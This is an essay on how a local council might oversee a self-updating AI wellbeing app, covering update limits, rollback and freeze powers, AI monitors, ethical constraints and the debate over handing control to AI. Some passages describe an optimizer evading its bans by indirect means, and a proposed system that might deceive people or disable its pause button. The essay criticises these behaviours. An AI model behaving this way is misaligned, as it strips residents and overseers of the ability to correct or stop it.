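In our town, the executive is the council's officers, the paid staff who run the app. They can watch every update, while councillors read a yearly report. The app also blurs Scheuerman's distinction. An update that teaches the app who enjoys yoga carries out the councillors' policy, but one that stops it offering debt advice to tenants changes that policy. The same update rule can produce both, and nothing marks the second as a policy change.

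In *SLOMODEMO*, a research proposal on democracy and speed, Kees van Kersbergen considers the theory of social acceleration rich but causally and empirically imprecise. The theory also fits the app imperfectly, because a council can choose how often its software updates, unlike how fast a pandemic spreads.

### How small steps add up

Councillors might try to control the app by ruling that no daily update may change any quantity by more than 1%. That sounds strict, but over a year it allows this:

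1.01³⁶⁵ ≈ 37.8

Suppose a rule lets each daily update to a wellbeing app raise or lower the frequency of any type of message by at most 1% of its current level. If 0.5% of the app's messages mention what the neighbours are doing, that share could reach 19% in a year without any update breaking the rule. Frequencies can also shrink. If the app offers debt advice to 2,000 people a month, it could be offering it to about 50 a year later, since 0.99³⁶⁵ is about 0.026.

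These are worst cases, but an optimizer's updates aren't random and can add up in one direction. If mentioning the neighbours keeps raising the score, the system will keep doing more of it. If each update were instead equally likely to move a quantity up or down by 1%, the quantity would usually end the year within about a fifth of where it started. The rule fails because it compares each version with the previous day's, while councillors need to know how far the app has moved from the version they approved.

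### Making rules without telling anyone

Under US law, a federal agency that makes binding rules must generally invite public comments and explain its reasons. Calo and Citron (2021) warn in *The Automated Administrative State* that agencies can avoid these requirements by writing policy into software, which in effect lets programmers make the rules. Colorado's benefits system applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through public comment. It ended some breast cancer patients' health coverage because of income limits that no law authorized, and it made staff ask applicants whether they were beggars.

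Arkansas held a rulemaking process before it introduced its home-care algorithm, but didn't explain that the algorithm would replace the nurses who had been assessing disabled people's needs. In 2018 a state judge ordered the agency to stop using it for that reason.

Officials mostly left these programs alone after installing them. If installing a program can amount to making a rule, retraining one may too, and a self-updating system might retrain every day. Public comment on each daily update would be unworkable, because a 30-day comment period would leave residents with about 30 consultations open at any time.

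The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr are less worried about delegation. The US Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its use of delegated power, and they argue that a machine learning system always has one because someone must set its objective. Calo and Citron doubt that a number to maximize is comparable to an instruction to officials. They have a point, since a law requiring officials to improve wellbeing would normally also set limits they must respect while doing it. And when a system's objective stays the same for years, a legislature can't tell from the objective how the system is currently pursuing it.

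### How an algorithm reassigned help in Jordan

A trial in Jordan used this kind of learning. In 2019 the International Rescue Committee, an aid organization, enrolled 3,770 Syrian refugees and Jordanians who wanted work. In *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment*, Caria, Gordon and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of help: 65 dinars in cash (about $92), information about job interviews and workers' rights, or a "nudge" (a job-search calendar and text reminders). A control group got none of these.

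The algorithm divided people into 16 groups by nationality, sex, education and work experience. For the first six weeks, everyone had a 25% chance of each option. Six weeks after each person enrolled, a researcher phoned to ask whether they had paid work. From the answers, the algorithm estimated the probability *p* that each option was the best one for each group, and used it to set the chances for the next people to enrol:

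chance of getting an option = 0.8 × *p* + 0.05

The 0.05 comes from the fifth of assignments that the researchers split equally between the four options, so that they would keep learning about all of them. An option that was certain to be the best would go to 85% of a group, and one that was certain not to be would still go to 5%.

The algorithm leaned towards the nudge at first, then slowly moved away from it after the 20th week. By the last week it was giving cash to almost 60% of new Syrian women without a high school education or work experience. This implies it put the probability that cash was best for them at about 0.69, which is (0.60 − 0.05) ÷ 0.8. Yet across all participants, the share getting each of the four options stayed fairly close to 25%, so a legislator who saw only the totals would have missed that these women had become more than twice as likely to get cash.

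The learning brought almost no benefit, because none of the options had much effect on employment after six weeks. The effects came later. Four months after enrolling, Syrians who had been offered cash were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in work than the control group. Caria and colleagues simulated an algorithm that aimed at employment after two months instead, and found that about 13.4% of participants would have been in work, compared with 12.4% under an equal split and 11.2% with no help.

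The algorithm had the wrong target, which the team had chosen mainly to suit the aid organization and its donors. The six-week measure may also have been faulty, because a stranger made the calls and some refugees may not have wanted to tell them about informal jobs. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis, 2026) reanalysed the trial with fewer assumptions. Its estimates are generally lower, but it still finds that personalizing help benefited the Syrians.

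After four months, cash had slightly raised Jordanians' scores on a wellbeing index, but their employment had, if anything, fallen. An algorithm maximizing wellbeing would therefore have been more likely to give Jordanians cash than one maximizing employment.

No legislature approved the trial, and none needed to, because an aid organization ran it with people who had applied to join. If it had been government policy, it would have raised several questions that a legislature should settle.

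| Setting in the trial | What a legislature would have to decide |
|---|---|
| The objective was paid work after six weeks | Is this the right goal, and when should officials measure it? |
| Groups depended partly on nationality and sex | May these affect who gets help? |
| There were three kinds of help | What else should be on the list? |
| A fifth of assignments ignored the results | How many people may get an option that looks worse, so that the system can learn? |
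| Only people aged 18 to 45 could join | Who gets no chance of help? |

The algorithm could never have detected that the list of options was too short. In focus groups, many women said they would like to start a business at home, such as a kitchen or a beauty salon, but none of the options was designed for that.

A legislature that had settled these questions wouldn't have needed to approve each week's shares. Each option had to go to between 5% and 85% of a group, so a share that started at 25% could grow to at most 3.4 times its original size, however often the algorithm updated.

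### Approving the changes in advance

US regulators already approve some changes to medical devices before they are made. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer of a device that uses AI can submit a plan with its application, then make the changes in the plan without applying again. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Some changes still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

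Councillors could ask officers for a similar plan. It might let the app re-estimate who responds to which invitation, provided that each new version predicts at least as well as the old one for every large group of residents. Changes outside the plan, such as a new weight, a new source of data or a new kind of action, would need a vote.

The FDA is independent of the companies it regulates and has its own experts. Councillors would be judging a plan written by their own staff or a contractor, so they would need independent advice. A device is also easier to test, because doctors can eventually find out whether a program that looks for tumours in scans was right. An update to the app could pass every test of its predictions and still make people's lives worse in a way that nobody measures.

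The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to go through a new compliance assessment after a "substantial modification", such as a new purpose or a new software architecture (Recital 128). But a system that keeps learning after its release doesn't need a new assessment for changes that its provider planned in advance and that the first assessment covered.

How much this exemption allows depends on how specific the plan must be. A provider could write that the app "adapts its messages to users' behaviour", which would cover the growth in messages about neighbours from 0.5% to 19%. Companies are also unsure about the main definition, which a working group of early adopters calls vague in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*. These assessments also concern compliance with the Act, so a system could pass one long after voters had stopped wanting it.

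### Expiry dates, limits and logs

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Scheuerman sees the growing use of such clauses as an admission that laws don't stay suitable for long. If the app's authority expired every 31 January, officers would have to win a vote to renew it, and it couldn't continue just because councillors ignored it.

But once thousands of residents rely on the app, councillors will hesitate to let it expire, and renewal could become a formality. It would be better for only the updates to expire. If councillors didn't renew them, the app would go back to the last version they had approved, and residents would keep their bookings and advice.

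The council also needs a limit on total change since the last approved version, because expiry dates don't control what happens between votes. If a quantity could move no more than 10% from its approved value, a system that raised it by 1% a day would reach the limit within ten days. The quantity would then have to stay there until councillors voted.

Officers can't list every quantity that might matter, so they could measure how much the updates change what residents receive. Each day they would run the approved version alongside the current one, without sending the approved version's messages, and count the residents who would have got a different offer from it. If the count passed 4,000, or 5% of the town's 80,000 adults, updates would stop until the next vote.

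As in Jordan, the total could hide large changes for a small group. Changing the app's offers to all 300 residents with a chronic illness like Denise's would affect less than 0.4% of adults. The limit would therefore have to apply to each group separately. Small groups vary a lot by chance, so their limits would need to be looser to avoid constant false alarms.

The council should also publish a log giving the date of each version, the reason for the change, the test results and the number of people in each group whose offers changed. Calo and Citron report that many older government systems kept no such records, which made it hard to find out why they had reached a decision. Few councillors would read 365 entries a year, so they would have to rely on the limits to identify the changes that mattered. The log would be more useful to journalists, researchers and residents preparing a challenge,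 who could trace when a problem began.

### Stopping the system and going back

Councillors also need the power to stop the app updating while it keeps running, and to restore an earlier version. They can restore a version only if officers have kept a working copy of it, along with the settings and data it needs.

Officials may resist orders to freeze a system. After the Arkansas judge ordered the agency to stop using its algorithm, the agency issued an "emergency" rule, claiming that this excused it from the normal process. The judge called this "manifestly preposterous" and found the agency in contempt. A power to freeze a system has little effect unless someone outside the agency can enforce it.

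If only officers could freeze the app, the executive would have the final say over its own system, but if a freeze required a vote of the full council, a harmful version might run for weeks before the next meeting. The council could let an independent auditor, or a third of councillors, freeze the app for 14 days while it arranged a vote. Opponents could abuse this by freezing the app repeatedly, so a second freeze on the same grounds should require new evidence.

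Reverting a system doesn't undo the harm it has already done. In Michigan, an automated system accused at least 34,000 people of unemployment fraud in two years. The state later reversed 64% of the fraud findings it reviewed and promised $21 million in refunds, but by then some people had gone bankrupt or lost their homes. Similarly, if later versions of the app had taught tenants to put up with damp, restoring January's version wouldn't restore the expectations they had in January. The council should therefore test risky updates on a few residents before releasing them to everyone.

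### What slowness costs

All these checks take time, and delay can hurt people too. Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* argues that democracy needs time for debate and scrutiny, but also says that a slow response to a pandemic would amount to a crime. In Idaho, people suffered because the state's health agency didn't update its tool for setting disabled people's care budgets. According to the court that ruled against the agency, it knew the tool needed recalculating.

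Legislators who had to fix every detail in advance would also rely on forecasts, which can be badly wrong. Before the results came in, the typical forecast among the aid organization's staff in Jordan was that 20% of people given cash would be in work after six weeks, but only about 5.5% were. The staff did correctly guess that cash would work best. In the simulation with the better target, adjusting the shares as results came in put one more person in a hundred into work than an equal split, or nearly 40 more people among the 3,770 participants.

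But a system can learn without updating every day. Caria and colleagues conclude that update frequency makes no difference to an algorithm like theirs in the long run, and that more frequent updates help only slightly in smaller samples. The council has even less reason to update daily, because it surveys life satisfaction only once a year, so daily updates can respond only to proxies for it.

With monthly updates, the app would have 12 versions a year instead of 365. Under the 1% rule, a quantity could then grow by at most 13% in a year, and councillors could discuss every version. But the app would respond more slowly to sudden changes, such as a factory closing and leaving 900 people out of work. For such cases, the council could allow emergency updates that lapse after 30 days unless councillors confirm them. Arkansas shows why officers shouldn't be the only ones to decide what counts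 as an emergency.

### Using AI to watch the system

Legislatures could also try to speed up their own work by using a second AI system to read the whole log, test each new version on thousands of invented residents and report what had changed. The system could also read everyone's messages, whereas a human auditor could check only a sample, but this would expose private information to one more system.

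Coglianese is generally hopeful about automation and suggests that algorithms might be more faithful agents of democratic institutions than officials are. But a monitoring system could miss the same problems as the app, especially if the same company built both. It would also influence what councillors discuss, since they would rarely look into changes it didn't flag. In the cases Calo and Citron describe, officials couldn't explain the one system they had, and adding a second could leave them relying on two systems they didn't understand.

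Councillors could test the monitor by having independent experts make 20 harmful updates to a copy of the app and count how many it caught. If it caught 18, councillors would know that it misses some, though real faults may be harder to spot than planted ones. They would also need to know how often it raised false alarms. At a rate of 5%, it would wrongly flag about 18 of a year's 365 daily updates, few enough for staff to check by hand.

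The monitor should report to councillors rather than to the officers who run the app, because if only the officers had good AI tools, the legislature would fall even further behind.

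## What should the system be forbidden to do even when it would raise the total?

Freezing the app or restoring an old version lets councillors respond only after it has done something wrong, so they should also decide in advance what it may never do. The hardest cases are those in which hurting a few people really would raise the total.

Suppose the optimizer in a city of 101,000 adults also decides which council flat each tenant lives in. It predicts the effect of moving 1,000 tenants, all of whom have neighbours who complain about them, to an estate miles outside the city. For a year, the other 100,000 residents would go from 7 to 7.1 on the life satisfaction scale, and the 1,000 tenants would fall from 6 to 1.

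Gains: 100,000 people × 0.1 points = 10,000 WELLBYs

Losses: 1,000 people × 5 points = 5,000 WELLBYs

A system that maximizes the total would move the tenants. It could have perfect data and give everyone equal weight and still do this.

### Three ways to rewrite the problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick would object to how the city makes its gain. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) treats rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good. These constraints forbid violating one person's rights even to prevent two other violations, for a reason close to Rawls's point about the separateness of persons.

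To build in a side constraint, the designers keep the sum but shorten the list of actions:

maximize Σᵢ Δᵢ(a), choosing a from A but not from F

The system's options should exclude forbidden acts, such as moving tenants against their will. It might be easier for designers to allow those acts and subtract a large penalty for them, but a big enough gain would outweigh the penalty. A penalty of 50,000 WELLBYs would stop the city from moving its 1,000 tenants. It would not stop a national system if moving the same tenants took 5,000 WELLBYs from them and gave 60,000 to 600,000 other people, because 60,000 − 5,000 − 50,000 is still more than zero.

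Derek Parfit described a different response, the priority view, on which a gain matters more the worse off the person who receives it. The extra weight for people below 5 is a rough version. A smoother one uses a function, g, that rises more slowly as satisfaction increases:

maximize Σᵢ g(uᵢ + Δᵢ(a))

Here uᵢ is person i's satisfaction before the system acts. If g is the natural logarithm, the small gains add up to 1,418 and the tenants' losses to 1,792, so the tenants stay. If g is the square root, which gives less priority to the worst off, the gains add up to 1,883 and the losses to 1,449, so the tenants have to leave.

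A floor adds a condition that every action must meet, however much it would raise the total:

uᵢ + Δᵢ(a) ≥ 3, for every person i

The table compares these rules on the original plan and three variations.

| Rule | Original plan | Tenants fall only to 3 | A million people gain 0.1 | Same losses, caused by closing a service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
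| No forced moves | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Goes ahead |
| Priority (logarithm) | Blocked | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| Floor at 3 | Blocked | Goes ahead | Blocked | Blocked |

None of the three rules is enough alone. A ban on forced moves doesn't protect people who lose a service. A floor lets the city make people miserable as long as they stay at 3. Priority can always be outweighed by small gains to enough other people.

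Floors are also hard to apply. Denise is already at 2, so a rule that every action must leave everyone at 3 or above might permit no action. If lifting people to 3 came before everything else, the council could spend its whole budget on people it can barely help. A more workable floor would forbid the system to push anyone below 3 or to lower anyone already below it.

Because predictions are uncertain, the floor has to allow some risk. If a walking group carried a one in 10,000 chance of a disabling fall and all 80,000 adults in our town joined, about eight would have one. A floor that allowed no risk would ban walking groups, so councillors have to choose how much risk is acceptable. They should also set the floor in terms of housing, income and care rather than reported satisfaction, because the app can keep that above 3 by teaching people to expect less.

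### What the rules cost

A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, can prove that no constraint raises the best available total, because removing options can't make the best one better. In the city, the ban on forced moves lowers the total by 5,000 WELLBYs a year. By the estimates of Frijters and colleagues, that is equivalent to sparing nearly 11,000 workers a year of unemployment each. Anyone who defends the ban has to be willing to tell the people who would have gained how much was given up.

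The proof assumes that the system's predictions are right. An optimizer that searches thousands of options for the highest predicted total will tend to pick ones it has overestimated. If half of the plans that seemed to justify a forced move would really lose as much as they appeared to gain, the ban would not lower the total on average. The prediction for a single plan also leaves out the effect of living under a system that might move you next. Tenants with reason to fear a forced move would hide their problems from the council.

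These are consequentialist reasons for having constraints, and they get weaker as predictions improve. Nozick's reason doesn't weaken, but he left open whether constraints should give way to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror". Few people would object to a compulsory evacuation if a river were about to flood the estate. But the council doesn't need its optimizer to have that power, because officials can order an evacuation under emergency law and answer for it afterwards. A ban that applies only to the system therefore has much smaller drawbacks than one that also applies to the state.

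An optimizer may also find a way around the ban, just as the chatbot that could no longer lie about bookings learned to talk users out of making them. A system that can't move tenants but schedules their repairs might leave the boilers of tenants who attract complaints broken until they ask to leave. Auditors would have to check whether these tenants move out more often than others, as well as whether the system obeyed its list of forbidden actions.

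### Parts of life to leave alone

Even a plan that harms nobody can involve matters the council has no right to decide. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use power over adults against their will only to prevent harm to others. This is the classic argument against paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good.

Mill, a utilitarian, argued partly from results. He thought people usually know their own circumstances better than officials do, so when the public interferes in private matters, it will probably interfere wrongly. An optimizer with records of thousands of similar people might sometimes know better than the person concerned. But Mill also thought that people develop their judgement and character by making choices, and that reason for leaving choices to them still applies when the system predicts better than they do.

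Mill's principle still allows reasoning and persuasion, so a plain invitation to a walking group would pass. An app that waits to ask until someone is tired isn't reasoning with them. Mill would also let an official seize someone about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them, since they don't want to fall into the river. Similarly, the app could hold a payment to a known fraudster for an hour while it alerted the resident.

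Even persuasion by the council seems out of place on religion and family life. Suppose residents who join a congregation typically become 0.4 points more satisfied. The system would start steering lonely atheists towards churches, and if one faith's members gained more than another's, it would favour that faith. Even if the system correctly predicted that a resident would be happier religious or divorced, the council would have no authority to act on the prediction. Designers should keep religion and family life out of the objective as well as the list of actions, because a system rewarded for marriages will find indirect ways to encourage them.

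A complete ban would hurt some people. A woman whose partner beats her may need to hear about a refuge, even if she hasn't asked. The council could tell all residents about refuges and leave any personal approach to trained staff.

### Data the system may not use

Residents rate their moods in the app to get help. The same ratings might help the council predict who will fall behind with the rent or decide whom not to hire. Under the GDPR, organizations may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. But a new law can authorize another use, as Dutch law did for SyRI until the court intervened.

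The council could adopt a stricter rule of its own, that nothing residents reveal about their feelings may count against them in decisions about rent, jobs or policing. It would lose some useful predictions, but it could still add protective uses after a public vote, such as checking on people who live alone during a heatwave.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act already bans one source of wellbeing data, AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and this year's postponement of the rules on high-risk systems doesn't affect it. According to the Act's preamble, such systems are unreliable across cultures, situations and individuals, and are especially intrusive where one side has power over the other. Making them more accurate would not make them less intrusive.

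An employer can't avoid the ban by saying the system is for staff wellbeing. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 say the medical exception doesn't cover detecting general aspects of wellbeing, and they rule out general monitoring of stress at work.

The ban is also limited to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it doesn't cover those inferred from typed words. It applies only at work and in education. It would stop a council from using AI to detect sadness in its staff's voices, but not in the voices of tenants who phone the housing office. Other uses of emotion recognition count as high-risk, so they fall under the postponed rules. A tenant who needs a flat can't easily refuse either, so the council should extend the ban to tenants.

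### Maximizing people's power instead

A different objective might make some of these prohibitions unnecessary. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes that AI systems should maximize people's ability to achieve a wide range of goals, without trying to guess what anyone wants.

For each goal *g* that a person might have, the system estimates V(g), the probability that she would achieve it if she tried, allowing for habits and mistakes. It then calculates:

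X = Σ V(g)²

power = log₂ X

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has an X of 2, which is 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has an X of 4 × (½)² = 1, which is 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities therefore rewards the system for making people's options reliable.

The system adds up 1/X across people, where X measures each person's power, and tries to keep the sum low, with a further adjustment to spread power over time. Someone with 2 certain options adds 1/2 to the sum, while someone with 100 adds only 1/100, so helping those with the least power lowers the sum most.

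This objective would handle the damp block better than life satisfaction does. Messages that teach tenants to put up with damp give them no new options, so the system would have no reason to send them. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, the system would also avoid offering more choices than people can handle, and would sometimes ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. They tested the idea in a small simulated grid, a far simpler setting than a town's services, with one robot and one person stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go.

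Heitzig and Potham chose their formula partly to protect a person's last choice. If someone goes from two options to one, the sum, which the system tries to keep low, rises by ½, and no gain to a single other person who already has at least two options can offset that. But each person who goes from 10 options to 11 lowers the sum by 1/110, so 56 such gains would outweigh the loss. The problem of the 1,000 tenants therefore remains when the system counts options, and the system would still need a rule against taking away anyone's last choice.

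Counting options also isn't neutral. The formula gives every goal the same importance, so the result would depend heavily on how designers divided up the possibilities. A resident might have 40 television channels, each counted as an option, and no way to visit her grandchildren.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their system might give people false beliefs about each other if that helped them achieve more. It would usually disable a button that would destroy it, and it might also disable its pause button if it estimated that it was greatly increasing people's power. They say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's combined power. In a public system, these effects are plainly undesirable. Residents who can't pause the system no longer govern it, however many other options it gives them. Heitzig and Potham call for independent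 experts to try to break the approach and for tests with real people.

### Authority that nobody can take back

Residents might choose to give up the ability to pause the system. For example, a large majority, tired of councillors meddling with a system that works, might vote to make the system's authority permanent.

Mill considered a similar case in *On Liberty* and thought the law should refuse to enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. We normally respect people's voluntary choices because we value their freedom, but this choice gives up all later freedom. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free". Similarly, we respect a town's vote because its people are governing themselves, and this vote would end their self-government.

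A permanent optimizer would go on making new decisions that nobody could overrule, including decisions about residents who were children when their town voted for it. People do make sensible commitments that they can't easily undo, but these leave them more control. A town that floods a valley for a reservoir can't get the valley back, but it can still decide everything else. Countries make central banks independent so that ministers can't cut interest rates before an election, and a legislature can still change a central bank's powers.

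A good record wouldn't justify making the system permanent. That record would come from years in which residents could have switched the system off, so it couldn't show how the system would behave after they lost that power.

Last month, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether humanity should hand decisions to superintelligent AI, a much larger version of this question. Some people defend doing so. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the essayist Scott Alexander on a godlike AI that people were convinced was fully aligned with their values: "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity." Teslo asks how anyone could be sure the AI was benevolent, and where most of humanity would get to consent.

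In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November 2026), Madison Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, safely hand authority to such systems. They think that once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare handing over control to using self-driving cars, which they say people should do once the cars are safer than human drivers.

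Opponents reject both the goal and the idea that it is inevitable. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written three days earlier that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). In a lecture covered in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), OpenAI's Dean Ball said he despised the "silent consensus" that AI will displace humans. He said people accept it because they think displacement is inevitable, not because they think it is good. But he conceded that if AI-run companies began to beat human competitors, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

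Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he considers handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but has a mixed view of letting it complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different.

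Critics doubt that the companies' plans match these statements. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks. In February he had said of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though he has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many decisions even if that makes the decisions worse. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks that Amodei has been consistent, but that most AI companies know a handover is unwanted and have no better plan. Mowshowitz considers every alternative worse than a handover, except not building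 superintelligent AI.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful for a wellbeing optimizer. Planning routes for bin lorries is a task, while deciding whose gain counts for more is governing. The self-driving car is a good model only for tasks, since nearly everyone wants fewer crashes and the passenger still chooses the destination. But even if no single step looked like handing over government, handing over one task after another could have that result.

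Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people. A vote would answer that objection but not Mill's, because even a handover that a majority approved would take away everyone's power to reconsider it.
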